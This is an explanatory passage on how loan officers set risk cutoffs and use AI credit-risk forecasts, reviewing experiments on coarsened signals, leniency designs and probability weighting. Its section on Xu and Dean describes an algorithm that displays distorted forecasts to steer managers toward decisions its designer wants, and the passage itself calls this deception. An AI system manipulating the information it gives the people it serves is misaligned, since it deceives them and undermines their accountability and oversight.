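*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test of whether a decision was based on the stated probability. If it was, then among cases with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict the outcome. Suppose a loan officer estimates a 10% chance of default for each of 200 applicants and approves half of them. If 6% of the approved applicants default and 14% of the refused applicants would have, the officer acted on something that the estimate left out. The paper applies the test to language models, but it also works for people. Because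 the test requires outcomes for refused applicants, it suits experiments that use old loans, whose outcomes are already known.

If outcomes are known for everyone, a researcher can also measure the loss from each of the two kinds of mistake separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for people who choose between their own judgment and an AI recommendation. It compares each person with an ideal decision maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions to do so.

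The lending equivalent is an ideal officer who approves as many applicants as the real officer but picks the safest ones. For the 1,000 applicants in the running example, the best possible profit is $137,900. An officer who approves only 200 people can earn at most $113,600. If the officer earns $90,000, then $24,300 of the shortfall comes from approving too few people and $23,600 from approving the wrong ones. The officer could recover the first amount only by changing the cutoff, and the second only by estimating risk better.

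### What bank records leave out

Banks rarely record an officer's own estimates, and because of selective labels they have outcomes only for approved loans. For example, in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) studied Prosper, a US website where individuals fund other people's loans. Lenders there funded 20,668 of 247,443 loan requests in 2007 and 2008. For the rest, more than nine in ten, nobody knows whether the borrower would have repaid.

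Fu and colleagues also had no record of how risky the lenders thought each loan was or how much risk they wanted. So they compared the returns on groups of funded loans with similar risk, some chosen by the lenders alone and some with the riskiest loans removed by an algorithm. That comparison can show who picks better loans, but not how much risk the lenders were willing to accept.

The average default rate on an officer's approved loans is not a reliable measure of the officer's cutoff, because it also depends on who applies. For example, two officers might both have a cutoff of 13.8%. If the first officer's applicants have PDs spread evenly from 0 to 40%, the approved loans will default at an average rate of 6.9%. If the second works at a branch where nobody has a PD below 10%, and PDs are spread evenly above that, the rate will be 11.9%, which makes the second officer look far more tolerant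 of risk even though their cutoffs are the same.

Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. An average includes many applicants whose risk is far below the cutoff, and their repayments reveal little about where the cutoff is. In the interview example, the default rate on approved loans is 4%, less than a third of the officer's cutoff.

### Comparing strict and lenient officers

The default rate of marginal applicants is much more informative, because their risk is at the cutoff. Bank records don't identify these applicants, but a researcher can find them statistically if the lender assigns cases to officers at random. Each officer then gets a similar mix of applicants, so a lasting difference in approval rates must come from the officers. The figures below are invented.

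| Per 1,000 applicants | Strict officer | Lenient officer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| Defaulted | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Default rate | 6.7% | 8.6% | 20% |

Both officers' average default rates are well below the lender-optimal cutoff of 13.8%, but the lenient officer's 100 additional loans default at a rate of 20% and lose the lender $36,000. If both officers judge risk accurately, 20% lies between their two cutoffs, and it approximates both more closely when the officers are closer in leniency. The lenient officer's loans provide the missing outcomes for people the strict officer would have refused.

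Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used this method at a British lender that makes small loans at very high interest rates. A blind rotation system assigned each new walk-in applicant to a loan examiner. Examiners could approve or refuse but had no control over the amount or the interest rate. The data cover 45,507 first-time applications and 254 examiners.

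The lender matched foreign-born applicants with examiners of the same background, so assignment was random only within a branch and nationality, and the researchers adjusted for this. They scored each examiner's leniency using the examiner's other applicants, so that an applicant's own result could not affect the score. The share of applicants who took out a loan differed by 36 percentage points between the strictest and the most lenient examiner. Dobbie and colleagues used these differences to compare the profit on marginal applicants from different groups and to study the effect of pay. They did not convert the differences into a cutoff on the PD.

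The method requires officers to affect repayment only through the decision to lend. An officer who also chased late payments would break this rule. The method also requires the lenient officer to approve everyone the strict officer would approve. This assumption, called monotonicity, can fail if one officer is a worse judge of risk.

For instance, the lenient officer in the table might refuse 50 applicants whom the strict officer approves and who all repay. The lenient officer would then be making 150 loans that the strict one would refuse, and the 20 extra defaults would be 13.3% of those loans instead of 20%. Loans that seemed to lose money would be slightly profitable. Dobbie and colleagues report suggestive evidence that their examiners differed more in preferences than in how they read the same information, so this is less of a concern in their data.

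The comparison also cannot measure the risk of applicants whom every officer refuses. If all the officers at a lender are far too strict, their marginal applicants will show that the cutoff is too low, but not how risky applicants further above it are.

### Testing for prediction mistakes

Officers may depart from a model because they accept a different amount of risk, have information the model lacks, or misjudge the risk. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derives a test for misjudgment that allows for the other two reasons. The test checks whether some combination of cutoff and private information could explain a person's decisions if their beliefs were accurate.

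Such an officer approves only people whose risk, given everything the officer knows, is at or below the cutoff. The cutoff therefore can't be lower than the default rate among approved applicants or higher than the rate among refused applicants. In the interview example, the test would correctly place the cutoff between 4% and 16%, but it couldn't distinguish a cutoff of 10% from one of 13.8%.

Nobody observes the default rate among refused applicants, but random assignment limits what it could be. Suppose a lenient officer approves 90 of 100 similar applicants, and 6 of the 90 default. The other 10 might all have defaulted or all have repaid, so between 6 and 16 of the 100 would default if approved. A strict officer approves 60 of 100 comparable applicants, and 2 of the 60 default. Between 4 and 14 of the 40 applicants the strict officer refused would then have defaulted, a rate of 10% to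 35%. The default rate on the strict officer's approved loans is 3.3%, so the officer's cutoff must be between 3.3% and 35%.

That range is too wide to be very useful, but data on other applicants can narrow it. If the same officer approves people in new jobs and 12% of them default, the cutoff must be at least 12%. But if the officer also refuses some people in long-held jobs, and at most 9% of them would have defaulted, no single cutoff explains both decisions, because the officer is refusing safer people while approving riskier ones. Rambachan calls this misranking and treats it as proof of a systematic prediction mistake.

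The conclusion depends on the officer having the same cutoff for both groups. Researchers must therefore assume that some characteristics, such as time in a job, affect only the officer's beliefs about risk. If every characteristic could also change the cutoff, differences in cutoffs could explain almost any pattern of decisions. In lending, the profitable cutoff differs between loans, so the test should compare applicants for similar loans. The test also can't establish anything without some limit on how refused applicants would have behaved, because otherwise the officer might have known exactly who would default.

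Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges who decided between 2008 and 2013 whether to release defendants before trial. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear in court. The true share could be higher, because the test detects only mistakes that no allowed combination of preferences and private information can explain. Loan approvals fit the same framework, but Rambachan did not test loan officers.

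Some wrong beliefs also pass the test. An officer who thinks every applicant is twice as risky as they really are, and whose cutoff is 27.6%, makes the same decisions as an accurate officer whose cutoff is 13.8%. A researcher cannot tell the two apart from lending records alone, however many loans the records cover, and would have to ask the officers for their estimates.

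## An experiment with loan specialists who see a forecast

Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment is one of the best sources on how lending professionals use a forecast, because they collected both a risk estimate and a decision for every application. They ran it in October and November 2024 with 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States. The participants had worked in lending for an average of 12 years, though only about a third had experience at a bank or credit union.

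The applications came from Home Credit, a multinational lender that had already made the loans, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time. The specialists saw the size of the loan, the yearly payment, three outside credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in the current job. They estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time and then approved or refused the loan. They earned $0.10 for each correct approval or refusal, so the cutoff that maximized their expected earnings was a 50% chance of on-time repayment.

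The forecast came from an AI model trained on Home Credit's records of about 300,000 applicants. Its score was the chance of repayment, so a score of 70 meant a PD of 30%. After ten practice cases, each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw no forecast, and in another they saw the exact score. In the other three they saw only a "Yes" or "No" showing whether the score was above a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70, depending on the condition.

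### Accuracy, speed and demand

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Specialists were right 4 percentage points more often with the signal at 50 than with the exact score, and 6 points more often than with no forecast. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and approving everyone with a score above 50 would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists who saw the exact score could have followed the second rule without reading the application, but they were right only 2 points more often than with no forecast, a difference that could be due to chance.

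The 4-point gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 7.3 points. It falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications came up in each condition. Among the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, about two thirds of the total, the adjusted gain is 1.8 points and could be due to chance. But Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted the result in a plan they registered beforehand, and the signal at 50 beat the exact score in each of the five rounds.

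The gain might also have been larger or smaller with a different set of applications. The published regression statistics imply that all the specialists judged the same 50 or so applications, and the two benchmarks of 66% and 82% correspond to 33 and 41 out of 50.

Most of the improvement came from approving more applicants who went on to repay. Based on the published counts, specialists approved 74% of these applicants with no forecast, 77% with the exact score and 83% with the signal at 50. Of the applicants who went on to default, they refused 59% with the signal and 56% in each of the other two conditions. The signal helped most when the model's score was between 34 and 66. In that range, specialists were right 66% of the time with the signal, 61% with no forecast and 58% with the exact score.

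Specialists also decided faster with the signal at 50, taking 42.6 seconds per application, about 3 seconds less than with the exact score.

At the end, the specialists chose what help they wanted for two more decisions. Sixty-nine chose the exact score, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal, and 35 chose no AI. Those who chose the signal were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of the 10-cent bonus for it. That is far more than it was likely to earn them, since an extra 6 points of accuracy is worth 0.6 cents per decision. They may have been paying for an easier task or overestimating how much the signal would help. The answers are somewhat inconsistent, because the specialists who chose the exact score offered more on average for the yes-or-no signal (3.1 cents) than for the exact score (2.5 cents).

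Many specialists who wanted a yes-or-no signal set it to change at a score above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this reflects the specialists' training, which teaches them to look for clearly good applicants. A high level would make sense at work, since the lender in the running example, with a PD cutoff of 13.8%, would want a "Yes" only for scores above 86.2. But in the experiment, most specialists' decisions matched the 50% cutoff that their pay implied, so most of their mistakes seem to have come from their estimates and not from the cutoff.

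### How less information can help

Suppose a specialist reads an application and estimates a 35% chance of repayment, and the model's score is 60. The model has already used everything in the application, so the best estimate is 60% and the specialist should approve the loan. But the specialist may treat the two numbers as independent evidence, which counts the same facts twice. If two thirds of all applicants repay, combining the numbers this way gives 29%, and the specialist refuses the loan.

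Now suppose the specialist learns only that the score is above 50 and that such scores average 80. The same double counting gives an estimate of 52%, so the specialist approves. The coarser message leads to the right decision because it groups a weak "Yes" with much stronger ones.

Grouping scores can also cause mistakes. If the specialist's own estimate is 20% and the score is 95, seeing the exact score would raise the estimate to 70% and lead to an approval. Learning only that the score is above 50 would raise it to 33%, and the specialist would wrongly refuse. Grouping improves decisions overall only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

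Dreyfuss and Hoong describe this with a decision boundary, which is the lowest model score at which a specialist would approve, for each estimate the specialist might form from the application alone. They compare it with the boundary of a Bayesian, someone who combines all the evidence correctly. In this experiment the Bayesian boundary is flat at 50, because the application adds no information to the model's score. The specialists' boundary sloped steeply. The worse they thought of an applicant, the higher the score they needed before approving.

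The specialists' mistakes fall in the two regions where the two boundaries differ. In one region, specialists refuse applications they dislike even though the score is above 50, and in the other they approve applications they like even though the score is below 50. A yes-or-no signal is useful if it makes these regions smaller.

Specialists override such a signal when their own opinion of an applicant is low enough to refuse after a "Yes" or high enough to approve after a "No". In the example, if scores below 50 average 30, the specialist would follow the signal whenever their own estimate was between 33% and 82%. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that specialists in the experiment followed the signal with a cutoff of 50 when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%. Consistent with this, the signal made no difference when a specialist's own estimate was below 34%. Accuracy in those cases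 was 58% to 59% whether specialists saw the signal, the exact score or no forecast.

Double counting is only one possible cause. A specialist who gave the model too little weight would have a similar boundary, and the experiment can't show which error occurred. The method's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the cause.

### Where to divide the scores

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a Bayesian does best with the exact score. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that anyone else does better with some yes-or-no signal, provided its designer knows the specialist's own estimate in each case and can adjust the cutoff to match. Lenders rarely know that estimate, so they need a single cutoff for all cases.

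Raising the level from 50 to 70 changes the advice from "Yes" to "No" for applicants with scores between 50 and 70, most of whom would repay. It also changes who follows the advice. "Above 70" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50", and "below 70" is a weaker warning than "below 50", so specialists should be more willing to approve after either message. In the experiment, approval rates rose after both messages.

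At a score of exactly 50, approving and refusing are equally good on average, so a small change in the advice there does not lower the average payoff. If the change also has little effect on who follows the signal, and the cases where specialists follow it are typical of the rest, moving the level gains almost nothing. The best level is then close to the cutoff a lender would use if it relied on the forecast alone. The same reasoning applies to other payoffs, so the lender in the running example would divide the scores at 86.2.

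The results fit this theory. Compared with the signal at 50, the share of correct decisions was 5 points lower with the signal at 30 and 7 points lower with the signal at 70, and neither of these two signals was clearly better than no forecast. But the theory only identifies the best level for a yes-or-no signal. It can't guarantee that even the best signal will beat the exact score when the designer doesn't know the specialist's own estimates, so Dreyfuss and Hoong needed an experiment to find out.

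### Who gained from the signal

If specialists make mistakes because they give the model too little weight, those who trust AI less should gain more from the signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong measured trust in AI with a puzzle about a factory. An inspector who is right three times out of four says that a bicycle is defective, and participants estimate the chance that it is. They then answer the same question when the judgment comes from an AI machine with the same accuracy.

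The 36 specialists who believed the machine most, relative to the inspector, did about as well with the exact score (74.1% correct) as with the signal at 50 (73.7%). The other 113 were right 68.5% of the time with the exact score and 75.3% with the signal. This supports the explanation, but Dreyfuss and Hoong compared ten pairs of groups, and some of those comparisons would probably show a difference by chance.

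The results for gender are harder to interpret. After adjusting for the applications, Dreyfuss and Hoong find that the signal at 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points over no forecast and women's by 2.6 points. They suggest that men may be more willing to rely on AI. But the adjusted gains over the exact score were 4.8 points for men and 1.4 for women, a difference that could be due to chance, and in the simple averages women gained more than men (6.0 points compared with 3.7).

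Less experienced specialists gained an adjusted 7.2 points over no forecast, compared with 3.7 for more experienced ones, but that difference could also be chance. Dreyfuss and Hoong add that the less experienced group did 8 points worse than the more experienced group without AI, but this figure appears to come from regression constants that describe a single reference application. The two groups' simple averages are almost level, at 67.4% and 68.5%. The experiment is weak evidence that a lender should choose a different display for junior staff.

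### From correct decisions to profit

The specialists in the experiment were paid for correct decisions, but a lender cares about profit. If the lender in the running example had 100 applicants, 66 of whom would repay, it would lose nothing by refusing them all. At the approval rates in the experiment, it would lose about $36,200 if its specialists saw no forecast, $34,100 if they saw the exact score and $26,700 if they saw the signal at 50.

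These losses reflect the 50% cutoff that the specialists' pay implied. The signal at 50 still performs best because it led specialists to approve more good applicants and fewer bad ones. The lender needs to know whether a signal at its own cutoff would help specialists with a stake in its profits. The theory recommends dividing the scores at 86.2, but nobody in the experiment saw a signal with a cutoff above 70. A "No" at 86.2 would also cover everyone from applicants almost certain to default to those with an 86% chance of repaying.

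The stakes were also low. Approving every application that scored above 50 would have earned a specialist only about 12 cents more over the ten decisions in which they saw the exact score, on top of a fee of $16 to $40 for the whole survey. Winterfeldt and Edwards's warning about weak payoffs applies here. Specialists who risked a bad loan on their record might use an exact score better, or they might rely even more on their own judgment.

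The biggest difference from ordinary lending is that the specialists had no useful information of their own. The model had used every fact on the page and more, so the best possible decision depended only on whether the score was above 50. In effect, the experiment compared telling the specialists the best decision, through the signal at 50, with giving them a score from which they could work it out.

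An officer with soft information needs to know how far an applicant is from the cutoff, because that determines how strong the information must be to change the decision. A bare "No" doesn't show whether the probability of default is 20% or 40%. Dreyfuss and Hoong wrote in 2025 that they were running further experiments in which people have private information, such as interviews that the AI has not seen.

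When specialists have nothing to add to the model's forecast, the lender would do better without them. Following the model led to the right decision in 82% of cases, 8 percentage points more than specialists achieved with the best signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that a person must make the final decision, for legal and other reasons, and look for the best result within that limit.

### A different result in fact-checking

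Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied a similar design problem with people recruited online to check facts, and found no benefit from coarsening. They measured how often people were right when shown each possible AI forecast, then assumed that people respond to a forecast of 75% in the same way whether it describes a single case or is the average for a group of cases.

Under this assumption, one can predict the effect of coarsening without testing every version. Suppose people are right 60% of the time when the forecast is 60%, and 90% of the time when it is 90%. With equal numbers of each, they are right 75% of the time when they see exact forecasts. Now suppose the system groups these cases and shows 75% for all of them. Accuracy rises by 5 points if people are right 80% of the time when they see that forecast, and falls by 5 points if they are right 70% of the time.

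Agarwal and colleagues report that their method accurately predicted the performance of policies not used to develop it. They also describe the benefit of assisting people with AI predictions as negligible. Dreyfuss and Hoong similarly found that showing the exact score barely improved on showing no forecast. The two studies differ on whether coarsening the forecast can do better.

Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that the assumption fails when the person and the model rely on the same facts, as in their loan experiment. An applicant who looks weak on paper is more likely to score 55 than 95. A specialist who has read the application should therefore draw a different conclusion when told the score is above 50 than when told it is exactly 80, even if scores above 50 average 80.

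That is a good reason not to apply the fact-checking result directly to loans, but it doesn't establish why the results differ. Only one of the studies used loan specialists, and the messages differed too. The coarsened forecasts in Agarwal and colleagues' framework give the average score for a range instead of a "Yes" or "No". No published study appears to have varied these features one at a time. A lender considering a coarser display would have to test it on its own staff.

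Loan officers' decisions may depend on how the forecast is presented. In *Coarse categories in a complex world*, Graeber, Roth and Sammon propose that people rely more on simple categories when a decision is hard. Company earnings, for example, reach investors both as a dollar figure and as a "beat" or "miss" against expectations. If the idea is right, investors should react strongly to small differences around the line between the two categories and weakly to differences elsewhere. Lenders could likewise show officers both the exact score and whether it is above or below the cutoff, so that officers with soft information would still have the exact score they need. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test that combination.

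### A different signal for each specialist

Some specialists in the loan experiment followed the signals closely and others largely ignored them, so the best cutoff may vary from person to person. A specialist who is reluctant to approve loans may need the stronger endorsement of a "Yes" at a cutoff of 70, while one who approves too readily may need the stronger warning of a "No" at a cutoff of 30.

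Each specialist made only ten decisions in each condition, too few to estimate a personal boundary reliably, so Dreyfuss and Hoong used a hierarchical model, which combines each person's decisions with the pattern among similar specialists. The model estimates how readily each person approves applications in general and how much weight they give the AI signal relative to their own reading of the application. Dreyfuss and Hoong then simulated each specialist's decisions on 1,000 new applications and chose the level that produced the most correct answers.

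The model kept the signal at 50 for 55% of specialists, moved it to 70 for 30% and moved it to 30 for 15%. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that this would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points on average. That gain would be useful, but it was simulated, not measured among specialists using signals chosen for them. It depends on the model being right about each specialist and on specialists behaving the same way later. The second assumption is doubtful because accuracy with the signal at 50 appeared to improve in later rounds, though that trend may have been chance.

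Hoong and Dreyfuss registered a second experiment to test the prediction in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025). They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors. In the first stage, every participant would work with five kinds of signal, and the researchers would use each person's decisions to choose a personal signal for them. In the second stage, half the participants would get their personal signal, a quarter would get the universal signal at 50, and a quarter would get a signal that had performed best or second best across the whole group in the first stage.

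The last group makes this a demanding test, because a personal signal would have to beat both the universal signal that the theory recommends and a good universal one that the researchers had also chosen from data. The experiment was due to finish in June 2025, but the registry entry still lists it as ongoing, and no results appear to have been published. In a later abstract, Dreyfuss and Hoong still write that personalisation "can further improve outcomes". The more recent summary on Dreyfuss's page, *Bnaya Dreyfuss*, reports the benefit of the universal signal and no longer mentions personal ones.

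## Why human cutoffs miss the target

Most of the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment switched from approval to refusal near the cutoff their pay implied. But that cutoff was 50%, which is easy to find because it only means approving anyone more likely to repay than to default. The lender in the running example needs its officers to switch at 13.8%, and they might miss that cutoff for several reasons. Most of these would make officers too strict, but officers who adjust their cutoffs too little could be far too lenient.

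### Attention to risk

A default forecast informs an officer and also draws attention to the possibility of default. Green and Chen suspected that seeing such a forecast leads people to give risk more weight. They cite earlier studies in which people, including financial professionals, took fewer risks after a prompt to think about risk.

In their loan task, 1,100 lay participants considered applications for government home-improvement loans. These loans are meant for people on low incomes who can't get affordable credit from a bank, so participants had to weigh the risk of default against the benefit of helping. Half of the participants saw a model's forecast of default, in steps of 10%. Within each half, about a quarter estimated the default risk of 40 applicants, while the rest approved or refused 30 applicants. Green and Chen gave these tasks to different people because asking for a risk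 estimate would have drawn attention to risk. They used the average estimate for each applicant as the risk perceived by the participants who made loan decisions.

The forecast lowered participants' average risk estimate from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. The refusal rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, although the lower estimates should have made refusals much rarer. At any given level of perceived risk, participants who saw the forecast were therefore more likely to refuse. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of refusal was 18.8% with the forecast and 8.7% without it. The published regression implies that the revealed cutoff, the perceived risk at which half the applicants are refused, fell from about 69% to about 52%.

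Green and Chen report that this shift in attitude reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points in a simulation. If the forecast had changed only the risk estimates, refusals would have fallen from 22.2% with no forecast to 14.9%. With the change in attitude as well, they rose to 23.2%, so the forecast reduced approvals by only about one point overall.

These results could also arise if participants refused roughly the worst fifth of the applications they saw, whatever the level of risk. Because the forecast lowered the perceived risk of 92% of applicants, this habit would have lowered the revealed cutoff even if no one became more averse to risk. This explanation is hard to rule out because no participant gave both an estimate and a decision.

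Greater caution can also bring a cutoff closer to its target. Green and Chen paid participants a flat fee for their decisions, so no cutoff earned them more than another. Green and Chen regard the extra refusals as harmful because the programme exists to help people whom banks turn down. For a commercial lender with the payoffs in the running example, a 52% cutoff would be far too lenient, but better than 69%.

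The effect may also depend on the setting. Another 1,040 participants decided whether to release criminal defendants before trial. The forecast made them more likely to detain defendants they saw as high-risk and less likely to detain those they saw as low-risk, but their revealed cutoff stayed at about 45%. In the simulation, this sharper response to risk widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points. Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed.

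Loan officers think about default every day, so a forecast might do little to increase their attention to it. But Green and Chen cite evidence that experience does not protect financial professionals from the effects of such prompts. Participants may not notice the change in themselves. Those who saw a forecast expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

### Misread probabilities

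The tendency to inflate small probabilities and shrink large ones can also move an officer's cutoff. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe it with a weighting function:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is how large it feels. When γ and δ are both 1, w(p) equals p. A lower γ makes mid-range probabilities harder to tell apart, and a higher δ makes every probability feel larger. In Xu and Dean's example, δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, so a loan manager treats an 80% chance of repayment as 67%, which means a PD of 20% feels like 33%.

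With these settings, the function takes the square root of the odds. The lender in the running example should stop approving at odds of default of 0.16, but a manager who read forecasts this way would perceive odds of 0.0256 as 0.16 and stop at a PD of 2.5%. Xu and Dean chose their numbers for illustration. The milder setting that Nizri and colleagues took from an international survey gives a cutoff of 7.5%.

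The wording of the forecast can also affect the cutoff. Under the formula that Nizri and colleagues use, a 95% chance of repayment feels like 86%. An officer who saw the chance of repayment instead of the PD would therefore set the cutoff at a PD of about 5%.

Misreading the probability of default (PD) makes officers too strict only when the right cutoff is low. If the right cutoff were 86%, an officer would approve applicants with PDs well above it, because very high PDs seem lower to the officer than they are. In Xu and Dean's example, a probability of 50% is not distorted.

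Nizri and colleagues tested whether forecasts adjusted for this distortion would influence decisions more. They divided 175 lay participants into five groups and asked each person to act as a loan officer on 20 past loans. One group saw a neural network's raw forecasts and another saw calibrated forecasts. Two more groups saw raw or calibrated forecasts that the researchers had made more extreme to offset the distortion. The last group saw similar numbers but random loan outcomes.

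Calibration alone reduced the average gap between forecasts and observed rates from 6.4 to 0.6 percentage points, but participants' ratings followed the forecasts no more closely. Ratings most closely followed the forecasts that were both calibrated and adjusted, although the advantage over forecasts that were only adjusted could be due to chance. Participants said they trusted all the forecasts about equally, except that average trust was lower in the group with random outcomes.

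The result is consistent with people misreading probabilities, but more extreme numbers might also be more persuasive for other reasons. Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when an AI system overstated its confidence. They applied the same distortion to everyone and did not measure how their own participants read probabilities. It is unknown whether the adjustment would bring an officer closer to 13.8%.

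### Correcting the officer by changing the number

Xu and Dean go further, suggesting that an algorithm could learn how a particular manager responds to forecasts and then display whatever number leads to the decision its designer wants. For the manager who treats 80% as 67%, it would display 94%, which he or she would treat as 80%.

The algorithm could learn the manager's weighting function from past decisions, even if every earlier forecast was honest. In the model, it is enough to have varied records and at least two applicants who looked the same to the manager but had different forecasts. The algorithm's control over the manager's decisions has limits. For example, if a manager would never treat a certain kind of applicant as more than 70% likely to repay, no displayed forecast could lead to an approval that requires 80%.

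The lender would be deceiving its own staff, as Xu and Dean acknowledge. They warn of "accountability laundering", in which managers appear to make the decisions and answer for them while the designer of the algorithm gets the outcomes it wants. A lender could tell its officers about the adjustment, but an officer who knows that 94% stands for 80% may start to discount it, which would undo the correction. Officers could also discover the adjustment by comparing screens, since one might show a 94% chance of repayment and another 88% for the same applicant.

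Xu and Dean also consider a manager who finds out about the exaggeration and wants different outcomes than the lender does, for instance because the manager favours a certain group. If the algorithm exaggerates to offset this preference, the manager can work out the true forecast and act on it. The algorithm then has to exaggerate more, and its forecasts become less and less informative. When the lender and the manager anticipate each other, the algorithm can only provide a range that contains the true value, which is a form of coarsening. If the lender's and manager's aims are too far apart, it can provide no useful information.

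This part of the argument does not apply to an officer who shares the lender's aims and only misreads probabilities, and who might welcome the help. Soft information would still be a problem, because Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows everything the manager knows. An officer who has learned something in an interview needs to combine it with the true PD.

Correcting one bias can also make decisions worse if another bias was offsetting it. In *Second-best probability weighting*, Herold and Netzer (2022) argue that people's distorted sense of probability may compensate for other biases. In an earlier version (2011), they describe this distortion as a complement to the way people value gains and losses.

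Suppose, for example, that a loan officer's feelings about money grow with its square root, so that a loss of $5,000 feels only 2.5 times as large as a gain of $800. With an accurate sense of probability, this officer would approve anyone with a PD below 28.6%, and the lender in the running example would lose about $20,000 on its 1,000 applicants. If the officer also misread probabilities as Xu and Dean's manager does, the two errors would cancel exactly and the cutoff would be 13.8%. If the lender then corrected only the officer's sense of probability, the officer's approvals would lose money instead of making it. Herold and Netzer's argument is theoretical, and there appears to be no evidence that loan officers' biases cancel in this way, but it is a good reason to measure an officer's cutoff before adjusting the forecasts.

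### Loss aversion

Loss aversion means that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size. If an officer counts losses λ times as heavily as gains, the cutoff becomes

G / (G + λL).

When losses count double, the cutoff in the running example falls from 13.8% to 800/10,800, or 7.4%. Over the example's 1,000 applicants, the lower cutoff would cost the lender about $29,600, or 21% of its best possible profit.

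The result depends on the officer regarding a default as a loss but the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid as a missed gain. If the officer felt the missed $800 as a loss too, both amounts would double and the cutoff would still be 13.8%.

It also depends on the officer judging each loan separately. At the best cutoff, the lender makes 345 loans and expects about 24 of them to default. It would lose money overall only if defaults reached 48, which is very unlikely unless many borrowers get into trouble together, as in a recession. An officer who considered the whole portfolio would see little risk of a loss and have little reason to be stricter. Managers who review every default individually may encourage officers to judge loans one at a time instead.

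According to studies that Green and Chen cite, financial professionals are more loss-averse than lay people. Loan officers are therefore plausibly loss-averse too, but this doesn't show how much loss aversion affects their cutoffs. Officers lend the bank's money, not their own, so a default may matter to them mainly through their pay or reputation.

Loss aversion would be hard to detect from approvals alone. Doubling the losses gives a cutoff of 7.4%, and the misreading of probabilities that Nizri and colleagues assume gives 7.5%, so an officer with either bias would make almost the same decisions. But the remedies differ. Adjusting the displayed forecast addresses misreading, while reviewing loans as a portfolio addresses loss aversion.

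### Cutoffs that move too little

Psychologists have studied cutoffs for decades using signal detection theory, which describes how people choose between two answers when the evidence is ambiguous. The best cutoff depends on how common each answer is and how good or bad each possible outcome would be. When either changes, people usually move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "conservatism," but the term doesn't refer to cautious lending.

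In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, Healy and Kubovy (1977) showed 12 Yale students a series of numbers representing people's heights and asked whether each belonged to a man or a woman. The men averaged about 180 cm and the women 163 cm, with plenty of overlap. In some blocks half the heights belonged to men, and in others only a quarter did. The computer displayed the proportion before each block, tested students on it, and showed the correct answer after every decision.

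Healy and Kubovy had students judge whether a height belonged to a man or a woman. When men become rarer, a person should require a greater height before answering "man". The researchers measured the students' cutoff by how many times more common that height was among men than among women. As the share of men fell from half to a quarter, the ideal ratio rose from 1 to 3, but the students' average rose only from 1.26 to 1.65. By a rough calculation, the students raised their cutoff by 1.6 cm, about a quarter of the 6.6 cm needed.

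Practice helped somewhat. In a second experiment, the average cutoff by the end of the session was 1.12 when half the heights belonged to men and 1.88 when a quarter did. In a version where men's and women's heights were harder to tell apart, the averages were 1.08 and 1.54. Other students, who had to say whether they had seen a number before, barely changed their cutoffs.

Payoffs seem to move cutoffs even less than proportions do. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people online which of two squares contained more dots. Sometimes a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one, and sometimes participants were told that one side was three times as likely to be right. Both changes should move an ideal participant's cutoff by the same amount. Participants moved theirs too little in both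 cases, and less for the points than for the likelihood. This matters for lending because payoffs determine the right cutoff for a given PD.

People may miss the best cutoff partly because they misread probabilities. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, used choices between lotteries to measure how each participant perceived probabilities and money, then worked out the best cutoff for someone with those perceptions in a visual task. Participants' cutoffs were still not close to it. A better predictor was how much a participant seemed to gain by starting to move away from the neutral cutoff, the one that would be right if both sides were equally likely and paid the same. People apparently move further when the first step looks more worthwhile, but stop before they reach the best point. That fits Winterfeldt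 and Edwards's observation that a moderately wrong cutoff often lowers the expected payoff only slightly.

In lending, the neutral cutoff is a PD of 50%. An officer who started there and moved only a quarter of the way to 13.8% on the log-odds scale would stop at 39%. The lender in the running example would lose money at any cutoff above 27.6%, so this officer would be far too lenient.

Experienced officers probably start from the cutoff they already use. If a higher interest rate raised the best cutoff from 13.8% to 19.4%, an officer who moved a quarter of the way would stop at about 15% and be too strict. If the rate later fell, an officer who had fully adapted to 19.4% would be too lenient for a while. Conservatism should therefore make cutoffs lag behind changes in the payoffs in either direction.

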